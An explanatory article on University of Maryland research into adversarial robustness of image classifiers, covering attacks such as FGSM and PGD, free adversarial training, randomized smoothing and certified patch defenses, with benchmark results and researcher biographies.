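# Adversarial robustness research at the University of Maryland: free adversarial training and certified defenses

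## Background: adversarial examples, two kinds of defense, and the Maryland groups

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker takes an image the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then assigns the image to a different class. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues both described the effect in 2013. Until then, researchers had judged vision models mainly by their accuracy on unaltered images, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019).

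Two groups at the University of Maryland, College Park, have worked on making classifiers resistant to adversarial examples. Tom Goldstein's group wrote *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which reduced the computation needed for the most trusted defense to about that of ordinary training. Soheil Feizi's group built defenses with mathematical proofs of robustness, and the two groups together proved limits on how much robustness such proofs can guarantee. Most experiments in the field use four public image collections: MNIST (small gray images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (much larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

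### Threat models, budgets and norms

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a stated threat model, which is the set of changes that the researchers assume the attacker can make. In most of this work, the attacker may change the image in any way as long as the size of the change, measured by a chosen norm, stays within a perturbation budget ε.

Take a gray image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. An attacker raises the first pixel by 3, lowers the third by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

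- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value: 4.

These budgets permit different attacks. Under an L∞ budget of 4, the attacker can change all four pixels by up to 4 each. Under an L0 budget of 2, the attacker can change only two pixels, but by any amount, even from black to white.

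Researchers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes L2 budgets hard to picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 change of 1.0 is enough to move one value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8. The same change per value produces a greater L2 length in a larger image. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 values, so changing every one by only 2 levels produces an L2 length of about 3.

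### Attacks, and training against them

A neural network learns by following gradients. For each training image, the software computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and then works out how the loss would shift if each of the network's parameters moved a little. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker with access to the network can run the same calculation on the pixels and move them in the direction that raises it. In symbols, the attacker looks for

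max ℓ(x + δ, y, θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters, ℓ the loss, δ the change to the image, and ‖δ‖ₚ the size of that change in the chosen norm. This attacker is content with any wrong answer. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong answer, which is harder to get, so a defense that holds against targeted attacks has passed an easier test.

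The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Shafahi and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y, θ)).

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ has one entry for each pixel value, and this attack uses only the sign of each entry, moving every value up or down by the full ε to raise the loss. This would be the best possible L∞ attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Because the loss is curved, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly computes the gradient, takes a short step, and clips any change larger than ε. PGD-K is the version with K steps. More steps make the attack stronger but slower, since each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network.

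Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense: the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the resulting images. Madry and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a min-max problem,

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y, θ) ],

where E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the attacker's images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it, and the choice of stand-in matters a great deal. Networks that trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM turned out to resist one-step attacks and to fail against PGD.

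Adversarial training gives a network partial protection against attacks but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Shafahi and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A network with ordinary training classified 95.01% of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy under a PGD-20 attack was 0.00%. A network trained on PGD-7 examples classified 87.25% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 45.84% under the same attack.

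Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per parameter update. Training on PGD-K needs K passes to build the adversarial images and one more to update the parameters, so it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation. With K = 7, a single CIFAR-10 model took about four days on one Titan X graphics processor. For ImageNet, Xie and colleagues used 128 V100 processors and Kannan and colleagues used 53 P100s, which put the method out of reach for most university groups. Free adversarial training removes this extra computation by using the same backward pass for the attack step and the training step.

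### Failed attacks and proofs

Adversarial training is an empirical defense, meaning that people trust it because known attacks fail against it often enough. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an attack's failure to find an adversarial example near an image does not prove that none exists. Better attacks soon broke many defenses that had looked strong when published. Athalye and colleagues broke a whole set of them in 2018, and PGD-based adversarial training was among the few that withstood their attacks. Some weak defenses work by gradient masking, which makes the loss so rough or flat that gradient-based attacks fail. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching in a different way.

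A certified defense provides a certificate, which is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated budget alters the model's answer. Alexander Levine, who wrote several of the Maryland papers, explains on his home page that an ordinary classifier outputs only a class, while a certifiably robust one also outputs a radius r. No change to the input smaller than r will make the robust classifier choose a different class. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for at the stated budget.

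For a fixed classifier and perturbation budget, accuracy under a known attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that a sharper proof can only raise. A certificate covers only its threat model, so a proof about small L2 changes gives no protection against an attacker who pastes a sticker onto the image.

Properties of neural networks are hard to prove. Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, but by 2019 they had not been scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes). Conservative methods scale better because they don't have to certify every safe input. Some of them track, layer by layer, every value that a changed input could produce. Others bound how fast the network's output can vary with its input. In 2019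 none of these methods worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, and Cohen and colleagues reached that scale by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, that decides by vote. To classify an image x, the procedure adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, and does this many times over. The answer is the class that f returns most often:

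g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here η is the noise, drawn independently for each pixel value with the same standard deviation σ. The noise is much larger than the adversarial changes it protects against, so a network trained only on clean images may misclassify the noisy copies. Developers therefore train f on noisy images.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already shown that such a vote yields a certificate, and Li and colleagues had improved it. Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Let p₁ be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x, and p₂ the probability that it returns the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within L2 distance R of x, where

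R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 2.33 at 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 60% to 40% gives a radius of about 0.13, a vote of 90% to 10% gives about 0.64, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives about 1.16.

The reason is that when the attacker shifts x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. To find that limit, Cohen and colleagues look for the f that would lose the most votes from the shift, among all those that match the observed p₁. With two classes, this f divides the space of images by a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes for the original class drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),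 which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). This bound equals R, since p₂ = 1 − p₁.

The argument doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size. Because f could be the flat-boundary classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p₁ and p₂ alone. Real networks are usually somewhat safer than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

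No one can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on p₁. They used one minus that bound as the upper bound on p₂. If the lower bound on p₁ was one half or less, the procedure abstained. They set the error rate α to 0.001, so for each image there was at most a 0.1% chance that sampling error made the certified radius too large. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that allows for about ten false certificates on average.

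With 100,000 copies, sampling also limits the radius to just under 4σ even if all of them agree, because a finite sample cannot show that p₁ equals 1. Certification takes 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Classifying without a certificate is much faster because it needs only about 100 copies. An attacker who stays inside the radius can still push the vote close to a tie, where the procedure abstains if the sample is small.

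The developer also has to choose σ, which affects how much accuracy the classifier loses. On ImageNet in 2019, the classifier with σ = 0.25 labeled 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0 it could certify a radius of 3.0, but only for 12% of images, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. These figures are all for L2 changes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for L∞ and other Lp norms with p > 2, the radius that a broad family of smoothing methods can certify shrinks as images get larger. Their paper, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, was a joint work by the two Maryland groups.

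### The people

Goldstein trained as a mathematician and works on optimization, the theory behind how networks learn. The University of Maryland's *Tom Goldstein* page lists him as Volpi-Cupal Endowed Professor. His recent work has moved toward language models. The ML Anthology's *Goldstein, Tom* index includes 2025 papers on more efficient fine-tuning and on models that reason in their internal states. Ali Shafahi, the first author of the free training paper, was his doctoral student and included the method in his 2020 dissertation, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Deep Networks and Affordable Robustness*. Amin Ghiasi, a co-author, also earned his doctorate under Goldstein, and Feizi was on the committee for his thesis, *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models* (2022). Shafahi and Ghiasi both listed Apple as their affiliation in August 2025 on *Stable Diffusion Models are Secretly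 Good at Visual In-Context Learning*, by Oorloff, Sindagi and colleagues. Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2025* program lists Mahyar Najibi, who also co-wrote the free training paper, among Apple's authors on a paper about compressing language models.

Feizi is an associate professor at Maryland and the founder of RELAI.ai, a startup that works on AI agents that keep learning after deployment. Robustness is still the first research theme on his page, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, now alongside the detection of AI-generated text and images, machine unlearning and the reliability of agents. Levine finished his doctorate in Feizi's group in August 2023 and moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where he does postdoctoral research on reinforcement learning. His Maryland papers addressed the two weaknesses of smoothing, its reliance on randomness and its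 focus on the L2 norm. Several of them did this with methods that hide parts of the image from the classifier instead of adding noise.

Sahil Singla, another of Feizi's students, developed certified defenses that need no sampling or voting. He built networks whose output provably cannot change by more than the input does in L2 distance, so a clear margin between the top two classes serves as a certificate. The results on his home page, *Sahil Singla*, are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, not ImageNet. He is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind and works on image generation and reasoning language models.

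Aounon Kumar connects the two groups most directly, since Feizi and Goldstein jointly supervised his doctorate. He graduated in December 2023 and became a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, where, according to his home page, he works on defending language models against prompts that bypass their safety guardrails. He, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi wrote at least three papers together. Besides the one on dimension, ML Anthology lists *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). A third, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (2023), extends smoothing from changes to a single image to shifts in a whole data distribution.

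## Evidence from attack experiments: free adversarial training

Free adversarial training needs one forward and backward pass per parameter update, instead of the eight that PGD-7 training needs. In the 2019 experiments on small images, it produced networks about as robust as PGD-7 training did. Later experiments weakened the case for free training, because PGD training is also quick with better training schedules, and newer fast methods give more robustness for similar computation.

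### The algorithm

A backward pass works from the loss back through the network, one layer at a time, to find the gradient for every parameter. Continuing to the input also gives the gradient for every pixel value, with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients from every pass, whereas PGD training uses only the pixel gradient from each attack pass.

Training software handles images in small groups called minibatches. For each minibatch, free training does the following, where δ is the current perturbation and τ is the learning rate (the size of a parameter update):

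1. Add δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass. This gives the parameter gradient g_θ = ∇_θ ℓ(x + δ, y, θ), averaged over the minibatch, and the pixel gradient g_x = ∇ₓ ℓ(x + δ, y, θ).
2. Update the parameters to lower the loss: θ ← θ − τ · g_θ.
3. Update the perturbation to raise the loss: δ ← δ + ε · sign(g_x), then clip every entry to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same images until they have had m passes. Then load the next minibatch and keep δ.

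One pass yields only one attack step, so the method replays each minibatch m times. By the last replay, the perturbation has built up over several steps, much as in PGD. The method sets the perturbation to zero only at the start of training. After that, each new minibatch starts with the perturbation from the previous one, even though the images are different.

To keep the total computation constant, the method divides the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m. If ordinary training would take 200 epochs and m is 8, free training goes through the data 200 / 8 = 25 times and uses each minibatch 8 times in a row, so every image still goes through the network 25 × 8 = 200 times. PGD-7 training for 200 epochs would need 200 × 8 = 1,600 passes per image.

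A network that sees the same images many times in a row may forget the others. Shafahi and colleagues checked this by replaying minibatches without any attack. Accuracy dropped sharply for large m but very little for small m, and even at m = 16 it stayed above the accuracy of a PGD-7-trained network on unaltered images.

In *FreeLB*, which Goldstein co-wrote, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) raise another objection. Because steps 2 and 3 use gradients from the same pass, the perturbation and the parameters are each updated using the other's old value. They call this the "stale gradient" problem and expect it to matter more when the steps are large, and free training takes the largest step the budget allows.

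### The 2019 results

The main test was on CIFAR-10, again with an L∞ budget of 8 levels. Clean accuracy here means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
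| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training took about a seventh as long as PGD-7 training, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Its robust accuracy was one point higher, but that lead means little because the PGD-7 figures come from a single model that Madry's group had published. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues trained the PGD-7 model themselves, and free training with m = 8 had higher clean accuracy (62.13% against 59.87%) and higher robust accuracy (25.88% against 22.76%).

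They also tested their CIFAR-10 model against stronger attacks. Robust accuracy was 46.19% after 100 PGD steps, 46.60% when the attack used a different loss function, and 46.33% with ten random starts of PGD-20 per image. To check for gradient masking, they plotted the loss around individual images. The loss was smooth and rose fastest in the direction the attack had found, as it did for the PGD-7 model. They ran no gradient-free attacks, citing an earlier finding that such attacks do worse than PGD against adversarially trained networks.

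The ImageNet results mattered most for groups without large clusters. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized image network, in under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 processors. With a budget of 2 levels and m = 4, it had 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% robust accuracy under PGD-100. The same network with ordinary training had 76.0% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Earlier ImageNet projects had defended against targeted attacks, and Shafahi and colleagues believed theirs was the first robust ImageNet model trained on untargeted ones.

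At a budget of 4 levels, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while PGD-2 training reached 36.3% in 10,435. With a much deeper network, ResNet-152, free training reached 36.0% but took about 2.4 times as long, which used up most of the time saved.

### The challenge from one-step training

Each pass of free training is an FGSM step of full size ε. Ordinary FGSM training also takes one such step per minibatch, but its networks fail against PGD. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attributed the difference to the starting point. FGSM training starts each attack from the unaltered image, while free training starts from the previous minibatch's perturbation. They saw little reason to expect a perturbation made for other images to suit the new ones, so they guessed that this starting point helps only because it isn't zero.

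They tested the guess by training the same CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, using three starting points for the perturbation, and attacking each result using PGD-50 with ten random restarts. Starting from zero gave 0.00% robust accuracy, starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from a random perturbation gave 44.01%. Increasing the step size from 8 levels to 10 raised the random-start result to 46.06%, close to the published figure for free training.

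Their method therefore drops the replays. For each minibatch, it draws a random perturbation within the budget, takes one FGSM step, clips the result and trains on it. Each update takes two passes instead of one, but training needs far fewer updates. The method reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes, compared with more than 10 hours for the original free training code on the same hardware.

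Most of that gap comes from training changes unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues also used a smaller network, low-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls once over the run. With the same changes applied to all three methods, reaching 45% took 6.3 minutes for FGSM, 17.4 for free training and 17.5 for PGD-7. Free training was then almost no faster than PGD-7, the method it was meant to replace. It gained less from the cyclic schedule and needed the equivalent of 80 ordinary epochs, while PGD-7 needed only 10.

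The claim that one-step training is as good as PGD training also needs qualifying, because in the same paper a longer, 69-minute run of PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy, well above both fast methods. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2 levels, one-step training matched free training's robust accuracy (43.4% against 43.3%) in 12 hours instead of 52. With a budget of 4 levels, its robust accuracy was slightly lower than free training's (30.2% against 31.1%), and its clean accuracy was five points lower.

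### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can suffer from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses nearly all its robustness to many-step attacks within an epoch or two partway through training. It still resists FGSM, the attack it trains on, so its accuracy during training does not reveal the failure. A random start makes the collapse less likely but does not rule it out. When they lengthened the FGSM step to 16 levels, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% despite the random start. To catch the collapse, they ran a quick PGD-5 attack on one minibatch after each epoch and stopped training when robust accuracy suddenly dropped. This recovered 38.86% robust accuracy for the zero-start version.

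They suspected a lack of variety in the training attacks. From a zero start, a full FGSM step moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, so the network may learn to handle those changes but not smaller ones. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8 levels, whose accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply for a change of 2 levels but stayed high for a change of 6. Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because free training also starts from zero and always moves by ε. It therefore only changes a pixel value by −ε, 0 or ε, yet its networks stayed robust.

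Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the network's weights instead of the attack. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and, every 100 batches, saved the current weights and a running average that gives recent weights more influence. Between two consecutive saves, the current weights' robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

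Pan then measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, moving the full length of the line removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, yet the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Because the loss barely changes along the line, it has almost no gradient in that direction, so training does almost nothing to move the weights back.

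This led to a simple fix, resetting the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added the reset to a strong one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and none of the four runs with the reset collapsed. Four runs are few, though, and by Pan's calculation the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

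The measurements are better at explaining why training fails to recover than why the drift begins. Pan's argument treats the drift as random noise that averages out. But in plain FGSM training, where Pan took the measurements, the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too, so the reset fails there.

### Free training in the 2026 benchmark

Methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks, training schedules and attacks differ. In *FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026), Pan and Yao retrained more than twenty methods in one codebase, using the same network for every method on a given dataset, 100 epochs, no extra data and three runs each. The perturbation budget was 8 levels. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, one of the top-scoring methods, but they released their code and full results.

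Their strictest standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The tester has no settings to adjust, so poor tuning cannot make a weak defense look strong.

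The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with training time in seconds for two of the datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 44.34% | 1,979 | 21.76% | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 |
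| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| PGD training | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |

How free training compares with PGD training depends on whether it used weight averaging, which takes a running average of the weights as the final model. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. If free training ran without averaging, it ties with PGD training on CIFAR-10 while using 28% of the compute. If it ran with averaging, it trails by six points. The memory figures suggest that it did use averaging, since free training took 1.40 GB, close to the 1.39 GB of PGD training with averaging and above the 1.30 GB without.

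Free training's tie came with lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10: 75.2%, ten points below PGD training without averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, free training scored lower than both versions of PGD training and FGSM with a random start. LIET took about a third more time than free training and was more than five points more robust on CIFAR-10. In November 2026, Pan reported still higher scores for the one-step method with the reset: 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet.

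Free training was more stable, however. Its CIFAR-10 score had a standard deviation of 0.17 points across the three runs, compared with 5.33 for FGSM with a random start.

### What later methods reused

Free training's shared backward pass has stayed in use more than the full recipe has. SORA, a one-step method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, computes its parameter gradient and a pixel gradient in the same backward pass, and Teymourian and colleagues note that Shafahi and colleagues used a similar trick. SORA still uses a separate pass to build the attack. It uses the additional pixel gradient to measure how sharply the loss curves around the images, and uses that measurement to set the size of the next minibatch's attack step. A related measure from the same two gradients gives early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, that measure began to fall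 about 50 batches before the network's accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

Adjusting the step matters most on unfamiliar data. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier one-step methods that work well on CIFAR-10 scored below 2%.

FreeLB applied the idea to language models to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to protect against attackers. Because changing a word can change the meaning of a sentence, Zhu and colleagues perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. FreeLB takes K attack steps with the parameters held fixed, averages the parameter gradients from all K passes, and makes a single update. This avoids part of the stale-gradient problem but loses most of the computational saving, because each update requires K passes.

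FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model of the time, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains are modest, but adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images.

### What attack tests can miss

Every robust accuracy in this section is an upper bound on the true value, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack. During the collapse that Pan recorded, robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step PGD attack while PGD-10 was breaking the network. Even a long PGD attack can rank methods incorrectly. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, the one-step method SSAT beat free training on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50, 51.5% to 48.8%, but lost to it under AutoAttack, 38.3% to 44.3%. The 2019 results for free training predate AutoAttack and are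 probably a few percentage points too high.

Attacking one model at a time also doesn't measure how that model affects others. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used free training to harden 36 kinds of image network. They then made adversarial images on some networks and tested them on others, allowing large changes of up to 16 levels per pixel. Hardened networks classified 48% of the images correctly when an ordinary network had produced them, but only 13% when another hardened network had. An attacker who cannot see inside a robust model can therefore do much better by making the images on another robust model than on an ordinary one.

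For very small networks, researchers can check an attack's estimate of robust accuracy against the exact value. Wong and colleagues did this for an FGSM-trained MNIST network with two convolutional layers, using a perturbation budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy was 97.5% under PGD and 96.8% with an exact solver, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for fewer than one image in a hundred. The exact calculation could not finish in a reasonable time at a budget of 0.3, or for networks trained on datasets bigger than MNIST.

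## Evidence from proofs: certificates from hiding parts of the input

Levine and Feizi built certificates by hiding most of an input from the classifier. Their method classifies many partly hidden versions of the input and takes a vote. A limited attack can affect only some of the versions, so if the winning class has a large enough lead, the attack provably cannot change the result. Their image results, from 2019 to 2021, are now mostly of historical interest because the 2020 method certified about 14% of ImageNet images against a small patch, while later methods certify more than 60%. Researchers in 2026 still describe the Maryland approach as the state of the art against tampered training data.

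### Randomized ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) addresses L0 budgets, which limit only the number of changed pixels. Its method hides pixels instead of adding noise to them. It keeps k of the d pixels in an image x, chosen at random, hides the rest and runs a base classifier f on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class.

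The network's input must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi therefore encoded each gray value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0), and used (0, 0) for hidden pixels. They trained f on images with pixels hidden this way.

Let p_c(x) be the probability that f returns class c when a random set of k pixels is visible. If x′ differs from x in at most ρ pixels, then for every class c

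|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k),

and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The proof uses the same random set of k visible pixels for both images. If the set contains none of the ρ changed pixels, the two partly hidden images are identical and f returns the same class for both. Of the C(d, k) possible sets, C(d−ρ, k) avoid all the changed pixels, so a random set includes at least one with probability Δ. No class's share of the vote can therefore change by more than Δ. The proof holds for any f and any new pixel values.

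A class therefore keeps its majority whenever p_c(x) − Δ > 0.5. An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. With k = 45 visible pixels and ρ = 8 changed ones, Δ is about 0.378, so a class with more than 87.8% of the vote keeps its majority under any change to any 8 pixels. For 9 pixels, the class would need more than about 91.4%.

There are too many sets of 45 pixels to try, so the method estimates the vote by sampling, as Gaussian smoothing does. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 samples per certificate and accepted a 5% error rate. When they repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 samples and a 0.1% error rate, the median certificates stayed the same.

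Showing more pixels makes f more accurate but also raises Δ. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier got only 32% of images right with 5 visible pixels. With 100, it got 98.8% right, but its median certificate was only 4 pixels. The best settings gave these results, where the median counts a misclassified image as having no certificate:

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median certificate | Median for the noise-based method |
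|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels | not compared |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels | 1 pixel |

The last column shows a method that Lee and colleagues developed at the same time. It replaces most pixels with random values, so the network cannot tell which pixels are real. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information about the original each method keeps for an ImageNet-sized image, treating all images as equally likely. With settings that certify one pixel at the same vote share, their own method kept about 116,000 bits and Lee and colleagues' method kept about 51,000. The ImageNet gap is also larger than it looks, because Lee and colleagues counted each color channel as a separate pixel.

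The protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images, which was 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet for unprotected networks. An attack experiment on 275 MNIST images suggests that the certificates understate the smoothed classifier's robustness. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat it, against 22 for the best earlier defense and 9 for an ordinary network. The true median is probably between the certified 8 pixels and the 31 that the attack needed.

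### Patches and exact votes

A patch attacker can change every pixel inside a small square placed anywhere in the image, which is a simple model of a physical attack such as a sticker on a stop sign. A 5×5 patch changes 25 pixels, so the L0 certificate applies in principle, but it is far too weak in practice. With 45 visible pixels on MNIST, Δ is about 0.78, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. This is because the visible pixels are scattered, so at least one of them usually falls under the patch.

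In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi made the visible pixels adjacent. In their example of a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image, four scattered pixels include part of the patch with probability 46%, while a 2×2 block overlaps it with probability 25%. Vertical bands worked better than blocks in their tests, partly because a network classifies images more accurately from a band than from a block with about as many pixels.

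Using bands also makes the vote exact. If bands can wrap around the edge, an image 32 pixels wide has only 32 bands of a given width, one for each starting column. The software can run f on all of them and count the votes, so there is no sampling error and no chance of a false certificate. On CIFAR-10, exact counting raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4% in a validation test. It needs 32 runs of the network per image instead of tens of thousands.

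The certificate comes from counting the bands that a patch overlaps. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of the bands of width s. For a 32-pixel-wide image, a 5×5 patch and bands 4 wide, that is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. At worst, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the winning class to the runner-up. Each moved vote cuts the lead by two, so a lead of 16 becomes a tie. The method breaks ties in favor of the class that comes first in its list, so a lead of 16 is enough if the winning class is listed before the runner-up. Otherwise, the lead must be at least 17. If each band casts one vote and only two classes receive votes, a count of 24 to 8 gives a lead of 16.

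The base classifier may also abstain on a band or vote for several classes. Abstaining raised certified accuracy in validation from 22% to 53% on MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10.

Chiang and colleagues, in Goldstein's group, had published the first certified patch defense shortly before. Their method tracks possible values layer by layer. On CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, it reached 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% clean accuracy, while the band method reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean. On MNIST the older method certified more images, 60.4% against 52.4%. Chiang and colleagues did not expect their method to work at ImageNet scale. The band method did run at that scale, but with a 42×42 patch it certified only 13.9% of images and correctly classified 44.6% of unaltered ones.

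The patch certificate does not cover small L∞ changes across the whole image, because these changes affect every band at once. When Levine and Feizi tested such an attack, the defended classifier did somewhat worse than an unprotected network.

### Later patch certificates

The first large improvement kept the same vote but used a better base classifier. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the hidden pixels along with the visible ones, while a vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and can skip those that are fully hidden. Against a 32×32 patch, about 2% of an ImageNet picture, the new classifier had 38.3% certified accuracy, compared with 14.0% for the 2020 version. Part of the gain came from better training, since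 a retrained convolutional network reached 18.3%. Classifying 1,024 images took 31.5 seconds instead of 149.5, or 3.2 seconds when using only every tenth band.

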